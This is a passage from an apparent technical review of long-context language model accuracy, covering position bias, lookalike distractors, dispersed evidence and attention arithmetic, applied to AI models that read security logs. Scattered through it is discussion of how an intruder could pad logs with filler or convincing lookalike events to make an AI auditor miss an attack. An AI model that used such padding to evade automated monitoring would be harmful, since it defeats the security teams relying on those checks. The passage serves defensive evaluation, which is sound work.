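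Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random, which made the right document easier to spot than in the 2023 test. This can explain only part of the difference in results, because Liu and colleagues had also tried random distractors and still found that models used the middle poorly. Training on long texts probably helped. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked a Hunyuan model that had the most trouble with evidence 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and found that this weakness shrank as training continued. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shaped position bias is present before any training, which would mean that training has to remove it.

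Small models still have a clear position bias. The three that Behera and colleagues compared most closely, with just under 3 billion parameters each, scored 7.5 to 10.5 points higher with the evidence at the end than in the middle. One of them also did better with evidence at the start, but a different prompt template cut that advantage from 7 points to 0.5. A bias measured with one prompt may therefore differ from the same model's bias in a product that uses another prompt.

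### The middle of a text full of lookalikes

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. They put a school arithmetic problem in the middle or at the end of each input. The rest of the input was unrelated prose, other problems with solutions, or other problems without solutions. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the models at the longest length, first with the problem at the end and then with it in the middle. The paper's text reports no results for the four newer models.

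| Model | Unrelated prose | Solved problems | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98% → 100% | 96% → 8% | 98% → 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% → 96% | 98% → 98% | 98% → 76% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% → 96% | 98% → 92% | 96% → 60% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | – | 100% → 68% | 84% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | – | 100% → 96% | 100% → 82% |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | – | 94% → 96% | 98% → 64% |
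| GLM-5.1 (newer) | – | 96% → 98% | 100% → 50% |

Placing a problem in the middle of a long input greatly reduced these models' accuracy when the surrounding text consisted of similar problems, but not when it was prose. Among the five older models' wrong answers, 76% matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Each score is based on only 50 problems, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 100% to 50% is far too large to be due to chance.

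The experiment moves the question itself, which is an important weakness because a model given a prompt full of unanswered problems may not know which one to solve. On inputs of 8,000 tokens, repeating the target problem after everything else brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their score with the problem at the end, so they could solve the problem once they had identified it. A log investigator's question is normally outside the log, so these numbers probably overstate how much accuracy it would lose.

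*Make Position Uninformative* (2026) points out that a user can count only on a model's accuracy at the worst position, because the user does not choose where the evidence falls. An intruder who can pad a log has some control over that position. Adding events after the attack moves its traces away from the end of the input, and adding events before it moves them away from the start.

### What a planted sentence can show

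The best-known test of long inputs is "needle in a haystack", which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester plants one fact in a long text, asks the model for it, and repeats this at many depths. A high score shows that the model can retrieve a sentence from any depth. But the sentence often stands out from its surroundings and shares words with the question, and the model only has to copy it. RULER, a test suite from 2024, adds harder versions, such as tracking a variable through the text.

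Veseli and colleagues separated finding a fact from using it by asking two questions about the same text. One text states that John's kitchen is marble-floored and that Ethan is in John's kitchen. The retrieval question is whether John's kitchen is marble-floored, and the reasoning question is whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room. When a model answered the retrieval question correctly, it also answered the reasoning question correctly 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. When it answered the retrieval question wrong, it got the reasoning question right 35% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

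Finding the passage therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for solving the reasoning task. Some of the remaining errors were unrelated to length, since one model scored only 60% on one of the four reasoning tasks without any added text. The passage's position mattered much less once a model had answered the retrieval question correctly, which suggests that most position bias arises in finding the passage.

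*REALHOP* (2026) argues that a correct answer to a multi-step question does not prove that the model used every piece of evidence. A model might name the account an intruder used because it is the only administrator account in the log, without connecting any of the events.

### Evidence in several places

An intrusion usually leaves several traces with ordinary activity between them. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) defines a measure of this, called dispersion: the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. If the input has *L* tokens, the evidence takes up *S* of them, and the stretch from its first token to its last has *H*, then

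$$D = \frac{H - S}{L - S}$$

The same formula works with log lines in place of tokens. In a log of 1,000 lines with five traces, the first on line 100 and the last on line 700, dispersion is 596/995, or 0.60. Adding 1,000 lines between the traces raises it to 0.80. Adding them after the last trace lowers it to 0.30, so padding can make the traces a smaller share of the log without spreading them further apart.

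In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into Balzac's novels. The text filled each model's whole context window, and the questions required either repeating a fact or drawing a conclusion from the facts. One test put the facts together in one paragraph and placed it at ten different depths. Another spread ten facts evenly through the text.

| Model | Window (tokens) | One paragraph: repeat / conclude | Spread out: repeat / conclude |
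|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% / 98% | 90% / 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% / 88% | 100% / 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% / 48% | 30% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% / 92% | 100% / 80% |

Only Claude Haiku clearly lost accuracy when the facts were spread out. Each score for spread-out facts comes from only ten questions, so one answer changes it by 10 points, but Claude Haiku also scored 30% or less on conclusions in seven of the eight other arrangements. GPT-5 mini instead repeated all ten facts when they were concentrated near the two ends, and none when they clustered tightly in the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili describe both failures as a collapse caused by dispersed evidence, but GPT-5 mini failed when the facts were close together, which looks more like position bias. They also warn that someone could hide information from an automated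 audit by scattering it through a document, though they did not test this against an opponent.

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) tests whether accuracy depends on the distance between the relevant documents or on their position in the input. Each question needed two documents out of 18, which the researchers divided into a beginning, a middle and an end third. Moving the two documents up to five places apart within a third changed accuracy by only about 3 points, but moving them to another third could change it much more. Ministral-8B, for example, answered 29.7% of questions with both documents at the beginning, 18.7% with both in the middle, and 21.5% with one in each of those two thirds. The researchers conclude that the worse-placed document limits accuracy and call this the weakest link effect, although 21.5% is about halfway between the lower score, 18.7%,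 and the average of the two unsplit scores, 24.2%.

A longer attack can leave more traces, which makes a model less likely to detect all of them. If a model detects each of five traces 90% of the time, independently, it detects all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

When the prompt named the two documents to use, accuracy in the last third rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points. Much of the failure therefore came from not noticing the documents, although the hint also made the whole task easier by reducing the candidates from 18 to two. With the hint, Qwen3-8B, the only model tested with long reasoning, did about as well as when it received just the two documents.

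Other work finds that distance matters. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, cites Baker and colleagues (2024), who found that accuracy fell as distractors pushed the needed facts further apart. In *DocScope* (2026), a test on long documents, accuracy fell as the gaps between evidence pages widened. But those gaps were not assigned at random, so questions that draw on distant pages may be harder for other reasons. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) found that difference in meaning between two evidence pages predicted difficulty better than the number of pages between them. It also found that questions drawing on two documents were easier than those drawing on two pages of one document (75.7% against 61.2%). If difference in meaning matters more than distance, intrusions are a hard case, because the log entries for a guessed password, a new scheduled task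 and an outgoing connection have little in common.

### Why a log is harder to test

Liu and colleagues could shuffle their passages because the order had no bearing on the answer, but the order of events in a log is part of the evidence. A login from a new country means something different before a password reset than after it, so moving one event may change the correct verdict. A researcher could run a fairer test by leaving the log in order and choosing where each excerpt begins and ends, so that the same attack falls near the start, the middle or the end. The surrounding events would then differ between excerpts, so the researcher would need many excerpts to average out the differences.

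In most of these experiments, the answer is also always somewhere in the input, so they measure something like recall and reveal little about false alarms. But Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also asked about facts that the text did not contain. Across all lengths, the four models invented answers to 13% to 26% of those questions. Telling GPT-5 mini not to make anything up reduced its invented answers from 26% to 10%, but when its context window was full, the instruction also cut the share of real facts it could repeat from 89% to 72%. A security team that gave its investigator a similar instruction might get fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

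Log lines also look alike, so the 2023 key lookup task resembles them more closely in form than the Wikipedia questions do. But that task gives the model the exact identifier to find, which an investigator may not have.

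## Experiments that vary the amount and similarity of surrounding text

Adding text to a model's input can change three things at once: the input's length, the number of separate items in it, and how many of those items resemble the question or the evidence. A thousand hourly reports of free disk space make a log longer and add a thousand items, but few of them resemble part of an attack. A thousand mistyped passwords also add items that do. If all three change as a log grows and accuracy falls, a researcher cannot tell which change caused the drop.

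The best defense for a security team depends on whether the harm comes from the length of the surrounding text or from its similarity to the relevant events. If length does the harm, shorter chunks would help, and an intruder could use any text as padding. If similarity does, the team has to remove the misleading events, and the intruder has to produce convincing ones.

### Length without distraction

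In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of input length. They used four kinds of problem: school arithmetic from GSM8K, multiple-choice exam questions, short programming tasks, and a simple task of their own in which the input lists the values of 50 variables and the model adds up three of them. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the two.

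They first checked that the models could still find the evidence. In a separate run, they told two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted only exact copies. The inserted text was essays by Paul Graham. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama copied 97% of the exam questions exactly, the same share as with no essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral copied 99% of the sums exactly, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 68% to 2%.

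Du and colleagues then made the inserted text less and less distracting. They first replaced the essays with blank spaces, then masked the inserted tokens, which sets their attention weights to zero. The model drew nothing from the masked tokens, but they still took up positions, so the question was as far from the evidence as before. In a fourth condition, they moved the spaces to the front of the input, putting the evidence right next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost with 30,000 added tokens.

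| Model and task | Accuracy with nothing added | Essays between | Spaces between | Hidden tokens between | Spaces in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96% | 85 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 88% | 12 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama, exam questions | 63% | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Llama, programming | 57% | 48 | 32 | 50 | 18 |
| Mistral, sums | 68% | 66 | 28 | 34 | 17 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 71% | 34 | 30 | 15 | 8 |
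| Mistral, exam questions | 54% | 20 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Mistral, programming | 35% | 35 | 11 | 8 | 10 |

(The starting accuracy varied by up to 6 points between runs, and each loss is relative to its own run.)

Essays reduced accuracy more than spaces did in every row, so the content of the text mattered. But both models also lost accuracy on every task when the added text was only spaces, and even when the evidence was next to the question. In one example, *x1* is 100, *x2* equals *x1*, and *x3* is *x2* + 46. A model answered 146 when asked for *x3*. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it worked out that *x2* is 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of *x2* and could not determine *x3*.

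The copying test is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a model can find the evidence when told to copy it, but the scored run didn't include that instruction. Copying also got worse in some cases. Mistral's share of exact copies fell from 97.4% to 68.5% on the exam questions. Training rarely includes 30,000 consecutive spaces or a gap of hidden tokens, so some of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input. Llama did worse at programming with hidden tokens than with spaces, which suggests that hiding tokens itself does some harm.

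Three closed models did much better with spaces between the evidence and the question, though unevenly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right at 30,000 tokens. GPT-4o lost 7 points on arithmetic and 3 or fewer on exam questions and programming, while Gemini gained 6 points on arithmetic. Anthropic's Claude (the paper gives the version as both 3.5 and 3.7) lost 6 points on arithmetic but dropped from 82.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions. That is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so Claude was probably declining to answer or answering in a form the scoring program did not accept. The published figures for Claude's sums repeat those for its programming tasks, apparently by mistake.

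### Evidence that shares no words with the question

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a needle-in-a-haystack test in which the planted sentence and the question share no key words. In one item, a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly on short inputs and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-input score at that length.

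*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, Chroma, 2025) points out that 72.4% of the items in this test require outside knowledge, so the test measures two abilities at once. That is fair, but it can't explain the decline, because a model that did not know where the museum was would also have failed on the short input.

Modarressi and colleagues also separated the effect of length from that of position by keeping the planted sentence at a fixed distance from the end while the text before it grew. Accuracy still fell on questions that needed an extra step of inference. It fell further when they added a hard distractor, a sentence that repeated the question's key word but had no bearing on the answer.

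In security logs, the relevant entry often shares no words with the investigator's question. For example, the question may be whether anyone copied files out of the company, while the log records only that a program called rclone started. A model can use that entry if it knows that rclone copies files to online storage, but ordinary entries containing "copy" and "file" match the wording of the question more closely.

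Chroma tested the same idea by varying how closely the evidence matched the question's wording. The researchers wrote eight versions of the evidence for each of two questions and placed them in essays or research papers of various lengths. They tested 18 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. On short inputs, the better models answered correctly with every version. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the versions that resembled the question less. The question and the evidence stayed the same as the text grew, so the difficulty of matching them can't alone explain the decline. The position of the evidence in the text made no notable difference in this experiment.

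### Lookalikes in a long text

In another experiment, Chroma kept the evidence easy to recognize and added distractors that resembled it. Chroma asked models for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the evidence was that the classmate recommended writing every week. One distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day. Another gave the classmate's worst advice. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy and adding four lowered it further, with larger losses in longer inputs. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, although the researchers had written all four in the same way.

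These are rather extreme hard distractors. A careful reader can rule out each one, but they nearly offer a rival answer, and one describes advice the narrator once thought was the best. The equivalent in a log would be a second account with nearly the same name as the stolen one, doing nearly the same things at the wrong time.

Claude models tended to respond that they could not find the answer, which in a log investigation would mean missing attacks. GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer, which would mean blaming the wrong account.

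To the researchers' surprise, all 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding essays were in random order than when the essays were intact. Gupta, Liu and Zou found that shuffling sentences greatly reduced performance on CogLoadBench, but their shuffling also broke up the problem the model had to solve. The evidence in Chroma's test was a single sentence, which stayed intact. A log mixes up both the background and the evidence, so the CogLoadBench result is probably the better guide to an attack that leaves several traces.

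Chroma then compared long and short versions of a more realistic task. The models answered 306 questions about past conversations with a user, first from a full history of about 113,000 tokens and then from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All of them did much better on the short version. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to work out from the full history how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, although the history contained both dates. Letting the models reason before answering raised both scores but left a gap between them. The comparison changes the length, the number of items and the presence of lookalikes together, so it measures their combined effect. This is useful to a log investigator because the comparison resembles reading a whole log versus reading only the relevant lines.

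In a last test, with no distracting content, the models had to copy a long run of one repeated word, such as "apple", with a single "apples" somewhere in it. They made more mistakes as the run grew from 25 to 10,000 words, and placed the odd word most accurately when it came early. A log of identical lines with one small difference looks much like this input. But in the test the output grew with the input, so some errors may have come from writing rather than reading.

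Chroma sells software that picks out relevant text for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable. It published the code for repeating the tests, but it presented most results as charts, which makes the size of the effects hard to compare with other work.

### Filler, random passages and lookalikes compared

The experiments by Gao and colleagues come closest to separating the three causes. They used questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which mostly require a single fact, and from HotpotQA, which require combining facts. Each input contained the evidence and distractors in random order, with enough distractors to reach a fixed length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The distractors were stock sentences, random Wikipedia passages or hard distractors. Each condition had 200 questions.

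The table shows how the accuracy of Qwen3-Next-80B, the strongest model tested, changed as the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens with only one kind of distractor.

| Question set | Stock sentences | Random passages | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 93.0% → 91.5% | 94.0% → 91.5% | 88.0% → 77.5% |
| TriviaQA | 99.5% → 99.5% | 98.0% → 98.0% | 93.5% → 87.0% |
| PopQA | 97.5% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 97.5% | 96.0% → 80.0% |
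| HotpotQA | 88.5% → 90.0% | 85.0% → 69.0% | 81.5% → 69.0% |

With stock sentences, making the input 32 times longer barely hurt Qwen3-Next-80B's performance. That seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that length alone does harm. Part of the explanation is that Qwen3-Next-80B is a stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B. The task also matters. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and with stock sentences it lost only 2 points on Natural Questions between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, but 16.5 points on HotpotQA. An investigation requires a model both to find facts and to work things out from them, and length seems to do little harm to the first but more to the second.

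The HotpotQA results also show that random text can lower scores. Random passages lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's score by at most 2.5 points on the single-fact questions but by 16 points on HotpotQA, and 13 of those 16 points were lost in the last step, from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. A question that needs two facts names only some of the things the answer depends on, which may make the passage with the second fact harder to tell from unrelated ones.

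In the column for hard distractors, the number of lookalikes grows with the length, so the table cannot separate their effects. *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length and the position of the evidence the same. The models tested did worse with more documents, which the paper describes as a separate problem from length. A log is an extreme case because nearly every line is a separate record.

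### How many lookalikes it takes

The main experiment by Gao and colleagues kept the length fixed and replaced more and more of the filler with hard distractors. If each hard distractor did equal harm, accuracy would fall in a straight line. They measured the departure from a straight line with what they call the drop ratio, *R*. If $A_p$ is the accuracy when hard distractors make up *p* percent of all the distracting text, then

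$$R = \frac{A_{0} - A_{10}}{A_{0} - A_{100}}$$

If accuracy fell in a straight line as hard distractors were added, the ratio would be 0.1, because the first tenth of them would do a tenth of the harm. The table gives the accuracies on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with stock sentences as filler, and the ratios calculated from them.

| Model | No hard distractors | 1% | 10% | 100% | Drop ratio |
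|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 0.50 |

(The paper's text gives 0.58 as the ratio for Qwen2.5 7B, but its own accuracies give that figure for Llama 3.1 8B.)

The first tenth of the hard distractors therefore caused at least half of the harm. Gao and colleagues call this the "first drop of ink" effect and attribute it to competition for attention, in which a few hard distractors can outweigh a large amount of filler.

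The name makes the effect sound more sudden than it is. Each passage had 100 to 150 tokens, so an input of 128,000 tokens held about a thousand passages, and 10% of those is about a hundred lookalikes. With 1%, or about ten, only the smallest model clearly lost accuracy. The other changes in that column are small enough to be chance with 200 questions. The ratio also varied between question sets. For Qwen3-Next-80B it was 0.67 on HotpotQA but 0.22 on PopQA, where the decline was much closer to a straight line.

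An AuditBench chunk of 1,000 raw log lines is about the same size as these inputs, and its lines are about as long as the passages. If the pattern carries over, an intruder could do most of the possible harm to such a chunk with about a hundred convincing lookalikes. That assumes the chunk had few lookalikes to start with. On a busy network, ordinary users may already produce so many failed logins and administrator commands that an intruder would gain little from the resemblance of any added lines. Those lines would still make the log longer, and an experiment with a fixed length can't measure the effect of that.

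### What removing distractors achieves

Filtering out distractors also shortens the input, so an improvement could come from either change. Gao and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, starting with two inputs of about 131,000 tokens. In the first, 80% of the distracting text was hard and 20% random, and they removed hard distractors about 20,000 tokens at a time. The second had the opposite mixture, and they removed random passages at the same rate. Both inputs ended at about 27,000 tokens, but the remaining distracting text was 97% random in the first and 97% hard in the second.

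The two kinds of removal helped by nearly the same amount until the inputs had shrunk to 47,000 tokens. At that length, hard distractors still made up 44% of the first input and 56% of the second. The first input gave clearly better results only after the last step, which removed nearly all its remaining hard distractors.

The second input is more informative because it contained the same hard distractors throughout, about 26,000 tokens of them, and accuracy still rose as the random passages were removed. So removing text that doesn't resemble the question helped even when all the text that does resemble it remained.

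In a further test, the researchers shortened the input while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose in much the same way in all three cases, and they conclude that the gains come mainly from the shorter input. However, shortening the input at a fixed share also reduces the number of hard distractors. The test shows that the proportion matters little between 20% and 80%, but not how much of the gain came from having fewer hard distractors.

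Gao and colleagues recommend keeping hard distractors out of the input, even if that means missing some relevant documents. That advice suits a system that answers general questions, where several documents often contain the same answer. An investigator who applied it to a log might discard the only record of the intruder's first login, which could do more harm than the distractors would.

### Random documents that seemed to help

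*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), a well-known study, reached the opposite conclusion about irrelevant text. It gave four small models questions that people had typed into Google, each with a set of passages, one of which contained the answer. Hard distractors lowered accuracy, as in other studies. When the passage with the answer was next to the question, adding one hard distractor lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 56.4% to 42.8%, and adding eighteen lowered it only to 37.8%.

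Adding random passages to the prompt sometimes helped. Asked who owned the *Millennium Falcon* before Han Solo, Llama 2 answered "Han Solo" when it was given only the passage containing the answer. It correctly named Lando Calrissian when the prompt also contained passages about a novelist and versions of Android. On average, fourteen random passages raised its accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6%, and that of another model, MPT 7B, from 21.5% to about 29%. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped in some tests. The gain of up to 35% given in the abstract is relative, and comes from a test with retrieved documents in which accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points.

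Even in the original study, random passages did not always help. Llama 2's accuracy fell to between 31% and 47% when they stood between the evidence and the question, and Falcon 7B did worse with them wherever they stood. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that extra text might prevent a harmful concentration of attention, but they had not established the cause.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiment, got the same results, and found a more mundane explanation in the prompt and the length limit. The prompt told models to answer in at most five tokens, or to write "NO-RES" if no passage held the answer, and the software cut off every answer after 15 tokens. Many of the wrong answers were unfinished sentences or needless refusals. Llama 3 8B often filled its answer with underscores, as if completing a form, mostly when it had only the right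 passage to read.

The researchers removed the five-token rule and the option to refuse, allowed 100 tokens, and put the prompt in the chat format the models were trained on. The table gives accuracy with the right passage alone and with fourteen random passages added.

| Model | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9% → 61.0% | 81.3% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% → 67.9% | 87.0% → 85.1% |
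| Mistral 7B | 75.9% → 72.4% | 85.7% → 84.4% |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3% → 68.6% | 85.7% → 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% → 52.3% | 87.1% → 86.8% |

With the revised prompt, random passages no longer helped any model. With another revised wording, they still raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by about 2 points but did not help the other four models. The claim that noise improves accuracy has therefore mostly failed to hold up. A modest amount of unrelated text also did little harm, since fourteen random passages lowered these small models' accuracy by less than 3 points with the better prompt.

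This result failed because a strict answer format made irrelevant text look helpful, and similar problems may affect the rest of the evidence. In the tests by Du and colleagues, one may have exaggerated the harm that blank space did to Claude's performance. Mazuryk and colleagues tried the better prompts only with random passages, so the old prompt may also partly explain why Llama 2's performance fell sharply with a single hard distractor. Gao and colleagues also found hard distractors harmful, using a separate set-up with more lenient scoring, so the finding that they do harm is much more secure.

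### How much newer models have improved

Long filler harms today's strong models far less than it harmed the small models of 2024. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12 points lower on school arithmetic when 30,000 tokens of essays separated the problem from the question. In the position tests by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, the four newer models still solved at least 94% of school arithmetic problems placed after about 64,000 tokens of solved problems. This task was easier because the whole problem came at the end of the input, but the surrounding text was twice as long and much more similar to the problem.

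Small models have improved less. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) reports results for two of them on the test by Modarressi and colleagues. As the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2% and Qwen3 4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more ordinary question-answering task, both models started at about 85% and lost only about 10 points over the same range. A security team that has to read a log in thousands of chunks has good reason to choose a small, cheap model, so these weaknesses may matter in practice even if the best models no longer have them.

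The harm from hard distractors and from evidence that shares no words with the question has probably shrunk more slowly. Modarressi and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored higher on their test but still did worse as the input grew longer. Qwen3-Next-80B, from September 2025, could ignore 128,000 tokens of stock sentences but lost 6 to 16 points when hard distractors filled the same space. None of these experiments included the strongest closed models of late 2026, which probably lose less than Qwen3-Next-80B did. If those models follow the same pattern, an intruder would gain little from flooding their input with meaningless events and more from adding events that imitate the traces of the attack.

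## Explanations from attention mathematics and from models' internals

In tests by Gao and colleagues, a small proportion of hard distractors did much of the harm done by an input full of them, while filler did little. They explain both results with the arithmetic of attention weights. Other researchers have used similar arithmetic to explain position bias, and Kukreja and colleagues have looked inside small models for the parts that react to irrelevant text. Nobody can test every way of padding a log, so a security team would benefit from an explanation that predicts which kinds of padding do harm.

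### How much attention is left for the evidence

Suppose the evidence has $T_g$ tokens and the distractors have $T_d$ tokens. A proportion *p* of the distractors are hard and the rest are filler. When the model is about to answer, its last token gives each token of the evidence an attention score *z*. It scores filler lower by $\Delta_e$ and hard distractors lower by $\Delta_h$, so these numbers are the evidence's lead over each kind of distractor. A token's attention weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the evidence's share of the attention is

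$$\frac{T_g e^{z}}{T_g e^{z} + (1-p)\,T_d\, e^{z-\Delta_e} + p\,T_d\, e^{z-\Delta_h}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $T_g e^{z}$ gives

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b}, \qquad a = \frac{T_d}{T_g}\,e^{-\Delta_e}, \qquad b = \frac{T_d}{T_g}\,e^{-\Delta_h}$$

Here *a* is the attention that the distractors would draw, relative to the evidence, if they were all filler, and *b* is the same quantity if they were all hard. (The full formula has another term for the question and the instructions, which are short.)

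Gao and colleagues leave $T_g$ out of their published version, reasoning that the evidence is much shorter than the distractors. This effectively treats the evidence as a single token, which makes its share far too low. In the example below, the evidence would start with 3.7% of the attention instead of 83%.

The example assumes 128,000 tokens of distractors and a 125-token passage of evidence, so $T_d/T_g$ is 1,024. If the evidence leads filler by 8.5 and hard distractors by 2.67, then *a* is 0.21 and *b* is 70.9.

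| Proportion of hard distractors | Evidence's share of attention |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 |
| 1% | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.014 |

The first tenth of the hard distractors causes 87% of the total fall in the evidence's share of attention. Each tenth adds about 7 to the denominator. The first tenth raises it from 1.2, which leaves the evidence with about a seventh of its earlier share. The last raises it from 65, which leaves the evidence with nine tenths of the share it had just before. Gao and colleagues prove that the curve always flattens this way if hard distractors score higher than filler.

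How sharply it flattens depends on the length of the input. With 4,000 tokens of distractors instead of 128,000, the share is 0.99 when they are all filler, 0.81 when a tenth are hard, and 0.31 when all are hard, so the first tenth causes only about a quarter of the fall. The formula also fits the weak effect of filler, since increasing filler from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens lowers the share only from 0.99 to 0.83.

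### Measuring the evidence's lead

Gao and colleagues measured the two leads inside Llama 3.1 8B to check that real models score text this way. They looked only at retrieval heads, the 1% to 2% of attention heads that do the most to find relevant text. They used 50 questions to identify these heads and another 150 to measure the scores.

The evidence led filler by about 7 to 10 and hard distractors by about 2 to 3. The two leads differed by 5.83 on average, so a token in a hard distractor draws about as much attention as 340 tokens of filler ($e^{5.83} \approx 340$). In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the average difference was 6.52. The worked example uses leads that fall within the 8B model's ranges and differ by its average of 5.83.

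The difference between the two leads also fell from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were, so one pair of leads cannot fit the whole curve exactly. Gao and colleagues argue that this change strengthens their effect, because the first few hard distractors have the greatest advantage over filler. The change probably matters little, though, because the lead over hard distractors stayed between about 2 and 3. Most of the change must therefore have come from the scores of filler, which gets almost no attention once most of the distractors are hard.

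A more serious simplification is that the formula gives every token of one kind the same score. Gao and colleagues averaged the scores over each passage, but attention depends on the exponential of each score, so high scores count for far more than they do in the average. Two tokens that score 0 and 6 average 3, but together they draw ten times as much attention as two tokens that both score 3. A log line that matches the question only in a username could therefore draw more attention than its average score suggests.

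Attention share also predicts accuracy poorly. In the example, the evidence's share falls from 83% to 1.4%, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on such inputs fell only from 87% to 62%. With 1% hard distractors, the share falls to 52%, but accuracy barely changed. A model can evidently answer from evidence that gets little attention, perhaps because some heads have a much larger lead than the average.

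Gao and colleagues also tried to raise the evidence's share of attention directly by dividing all the attention scores by 0.9, which widens the gaps between them. In the worked example, this would raise the share from 12% to 16% when a tenth of the distractors are hard. But accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to work with undivided scores, and that changing them upset its other calculations. That is plausible, so the test does not refute the formula. However, the link between lost attention and wrong answers remains a correlation, because the one attempt to restore attention did not restore accuracy.

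### Why the start and the end of a text have an advantage

The formula ignores order, so it cannot explain position bias. Explanations of position bias start from two features of a model's design, the causal mask and residual connections. The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. A residual connection adds the representation each token had before the attention step to the result of that step, so a layer modifies the representation without replacing it.

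A model with four tokens and two layers can show how these features interact. In each layer, a token's new representation is half its current representation plus half the average of the current representations of itself and all the tokens before it.

After the first layer, the last token's representation is 5/8 its own and 1/8 from each of the other three tokens. The third token's representation is 2/3 its own and 1/6 from each of the two before it, and the second token's is 3/4 its own and 1/4 from the first. The first token's representation is still entirely its own because no tokens come before it.

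In the second layer, the last token combines these four results, again with weights of 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 5/8. The first token's influence on it is therefore

$$\tfrac18\cdot 1 + \tfrac18\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac18\cdot\tfrac16 + \tfrac58\cdot\tfrac18 \approx 0.26$$

The table gives the influence of all four tokens on the last one, with three variations for comparison.

| Layers | Residual connection | 1st token | 2nd | 3rd | 4th (last) |
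|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 2 | None | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Half | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 24 | Half | 0.997 | 0.003 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

With two layers and a residual connection, a token's influence plotted against its position forms a U. The first token has more influence because every later token already contains some of its information by the second layer. The last token has more because the residual connection preserves its information. The middle tokens benefit less from both effects. This pattern doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

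In the bottom row, which has 24 layers of the same mixture, the U disappears because the first token has almost all the influence and the last token loses its advantage. Real models also have dozens of layers, so a theory has to explain why this does not happen to them.

### Three theories of position bias

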